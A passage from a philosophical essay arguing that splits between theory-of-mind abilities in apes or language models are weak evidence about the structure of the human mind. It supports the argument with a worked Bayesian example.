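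Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. The same could be true of theory of mind. This is a good defence of the model's competence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the model to study people. If a model can attribute beliefs in its own way, we have less reason to expect it to show the same dissociations as people.

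Kosinski suggests that people and AI may have developed similar mechanisms independently, much as insects, birds and mammals each evolved wings. Even if they did, a split in an AI might reveal little about how the human mind is divided. Studying damaged insect wings would be a poor way to discover the parts of a bird's wing, because insect wings have no bones or feathers.

He also imagines a perfect working replica of a human brain in which a tiny room, with an operator following instructions, replaces each neuron. He thinks the replica would have theory of mind, and if so, an artificial system can have it. A split in such a replica would be excellent evidence about people, because the replica would have the same architecture as a human brain. But a language model is not a replica of a brain, so the thought experiment doesn't show that it passes false-belief tasks the way people do.

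Similarity to brain activity doesn't settle the question either. Trott and colleagues mention a study in which language models' internal numbers predicted up to 100% of the explainable variation in people's brain activity. Another study found that networks trained for other purposes, such as translation, predicted brain activity about as well. The match may therefore reflect general features of language rather than a shared way of processing it.

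Psychologists disagree about what computation people use to infer mental states, which makes it hard to establish that a model uses the same one. Hu and colleagues mention three possibilities. People may have a theory of how mental states cause actions and reason backwards from the action, they may imagine making the decision themselves, or they may infer mental states more directly from what they can observe. The inconsistencies that Muchovej and colleagues found in GPT-4o are evidence that it doesn't use one coherent theory, but people may not always use one either.

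### Why patients are different

Even if an animal or a machine meets the first three conditions, we must also assume that its architecture is related to ours in the right way before we can conclude that the human faculty has separable parts. Studies of patients rely on Caramazza's assumptions that healthy people share one architecture and that an injury adds nothing to it. Glymour represents this architecture as a diagram of parts connected by arrows, from which an injury deletes some parts or arrows.

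A simple example shows how much these assumptions matter. People can hear a word or see it written, and they can respond by speaking or writing. This gives four tasks: repeating a spoken word, writing a spoken word down, reading a written word aloud and copying a written word.

Suppose repeating, copying, taking dictation and reading aloud all have to go through one central store of words. A patient who can repeat and copy must have working routes to the store from the ear and the eye, and from the store to speech and writing. The patient should therefore be able to take dictation and read aloud. If we find someone who can repeat and copy but can't take dictation or read aloud, we can reject the single store.

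A tape recorder and a photocopier can together repeat spoken words and copy written ones, but they can't take dictation or read aloud. Their pattern of success and failure exactly matches the patient's, yet it is no evidence about whether people have a central store of words, because nobody could make these machines by removing parts from a person.

Nobody could make a language model that way either, because it did not start with the human architecture and lose part of it. Even a model that passed task A by the same means as people could have acquired those means without the connections they have in people. The shared-architecture assumption therefore fails for machines, and so does the argument that depends on it.

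### Shared descent and shared text

Chimpanzees are an intermediate case. They have inherited many of the same structures as humans, and biologists rely on shared descent when they use animals to study human disease. But both species have changed since their last common ancestor, so chimpanzees are not people with something missing.

Even in biology, this kind of inference is not straightforward. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's example of aflatoxins, substances that may cause cancer. To know whether rats are a good guide to the effects in people, we need to know whether aflatoxins act the same way in both, but if we already knew how they act in people, we wouldn't need to study rats.

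*Models and mechanisms* proposes a solution called comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with ours at the stages where the two species are most likely to differ. This requires some knowledge of people, but not a complete account of the human mechanism.

Something similar may be possible for theory of mind if researchers compare errors as well as successes. An unusual mistake is more likely than a right answer to reveal the method behind it, because many methods can lead to the same right answer. Monkeys and some young children, for example, go wrong when an object leaves its box and then returns to it. This hints at a shared mechanism, although nobody has shown that the mistakes have the same cause.

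Shared success is more convincing when it extends to many different situations. Trott and colleagues describe the philosopher Marta Halina's suggestion to test whether an animal responds in the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier. These look different, but each prevents someone from seeing, so an animal that treats them alike may have a general category of not seeing.

We could infer a split in people from a split in apes only if we established that the ape's ability to track knowledge came from a common ancestor, that people still have it, and that people added an understanding of belief without replacing or reworking the older ability. Children succeed with ignorance earlier than with false belief, and adults judge knowledge faster than belief. Both findings fit this history, but they come from studies of people, and they provide much of the evidence connecting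 the ape's abilities to ours.

Language models have a different connection to people, because they learn from what people write. This gives them a great deal of information about how people explain one another's behaviour, but not copies of the mechanisms that people used. A model can therefore reproduce human explanations accurately without revealing how the human mind produces them.

A split in a model may therefore reflect what people bother to write down. If that is why GPT-5.1 does better on hidden emotions than on the See-Know task, its scores are evidence about human writing, not about separate parts of the human mind.

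We can learn a lot about how a model passes task A from experiments on its internals, like those on Qwen, but these experiments cannot compensate for the lack of a connection between the model's architecture and ours.

### A weaker conclusion

A split in an animal or a machine can still rule out some explanations of human abilities. Suppose every person who can do A can also do B, and someone explains this by claiming that no system could do one without the other. A single system that does A but not B refutes this explanation, however different it is from a person.

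Most people who can read print, for example, can also read handwriting. Machines could read print long before they could read ordinary handwriting, so reading print does not require the ability to read handwriting. The obvious explanation for why people tend to have both abilities is that children learn both at school.

Theory-of-mind abilities could be linked in humans without being a single capacity. Conversation may teach children about several mental states at once. Two abilities may develop at the same age, or both may improve with vocabulary and self-control. A split between abilities in an animal or a machine gives us a reason to look for explanations like these.

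But this conclusion can be too easy to reach. For any two tests with a limited number of questions, someone could write a program that contains the answers to one and not the other. The program would show that the tests don't need a shared mechanism, but we could have known that without writing it. A split between tasks A and B is more interesting when nobody trained the system specifically for A and it can also do A in unfamiliar settings. The split then suggests that there is a general way of doing A that doesn't also make a system able to do B.

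Even the weaker conclusion requires that the system have the ability A is meant to measure. The argument by Phillips and his colleagues that knowledge comes before belief depends on this. If monkeys can attribute knowledge but not belief, then attributing knowledge cannot require attributing belief. But if they have only awareness relations, they may not be attributing knowledge at all, and attributing knowledge could still require attributing belief.

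Trott and colleagues use GPT-3 for a similarly modest purpose, to test how much a system can learn from language alone. Its better-than-chance score shows that exposure to language can in principle produce some sensitivity to what people believe, but not that children acquire this sensitivity in the same way. GPT-3 had learned from more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has encountered. Trott and colleagues also point out that people could have an inborn ability to understand minds, and that this ability could produce the language patterns the model imitates.

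### Whether people join what other systems keep apart

Two abilities could be separate in apes and machines and still form one capacity in people. For example, a person who reads both print and handwriting uses much of the same knowledge of letters and words for each. Machines could read print well before they could read handwriting, but it would be misleading to infer from this that the person has two separate abilities.

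Evolution and development can also join parts that remain separate in other species. The two halves of the lower jaw stay separate in many lemurs, but in people they fuse during infancy. The lemur jaw is evidence that a lower jaw can consist of two bones, but not that an adult human's does.

Theory of mind might have a similar history. Young children may begin with something like the monkeys' awareness relations and later acquire a concept of belief that incorporates them. Adults would then use one system to represent both what people know and what they wrongly believe. Alternatively, adults might keep the older ability alongside the new one, as the two-system theory proposes. Monkeys would show the same split in either case.

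The problem also affects evidence that abilities go together. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98, across the 11 models he tested, between two types of false-belief task, one about misleading labels and one about objects that change place. He took this as evidence that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, explained the models' performance on both. The models ranged from a very small one, which solved no tasks, to GPT-4, so the correlation would probably have been high whatever the two tasks required. But even a better study of this kind would not show that people use one ability for both tasks. For the same reason, it is hard to see why a split in a model would show that the human faculty has separate parts.

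### How much a split should change our minds

This suggests that a split in another system is weak evidence about people, though weak evidence can still be useful. We can use Bayes' theorem to compare the evidence from apes with the evidence from machines. Suppose that, before seeing any split, we think two human abilities are equally likely to have separate parts or to form a single capacity. The numbers that follow are invented, like those in Davies's example about patients.

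Let *p* be the probability that the animal or machine passes task A by human means. If the human abilities are separate, suppose that the probability of a split is 0.6. If they form a single capacity and the system shares it, a split should be unusual, so we can give it a probability of 0.1. But if the system uses other means, the structure of the human mind makes no difference, and the probability remains 0.6. So if the human abilities form a single capacity,

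probability of a split = *p* × 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.6.

If we think apes are fairly likely to use the same means as humans and set *p* at 0.8, the probability of seeing the split if the human faculty is a single capacity is 0.2. The split is three times as probable if the human abilities are separate, so our belief that they are separate should rise from 50% to 75%. For a machine with *p* at 0.2, the probability under a single capacity is 0.5. The split is then only 1.2 times as probable if the abilities are separate, and our belief should rise from 50% to about 55%.

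| Probability that the system uses human means | Probability of a split if human abilities are separate | Probability of a split if they are one capacity | Belief in separate parts after seeing a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.8 (ape) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 0.2 (machine) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |

Somebody who doubts that apes solve the tasks the way humans do might prefer the middle row. The figure for apes also depends on having ruled out task demands, because a single capacity could easily produce a split if task B is harder. Suppose it did so half the time in a system that shares that capacity. The 0.1 in the formula would become 0.5, and an ape's split would raise our belief in separate parts only to about 54%, no higher than a machine's split would.

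Once one language model has shown a split, finding it in nine more with similar training may add almost no evidence about people, because such models are far from independent. Ten independent splits, each 1.2 times as probable if the human abilities are separate as if they are a single capacity, would together raise our belief that they are separate from 50% to about 86%.
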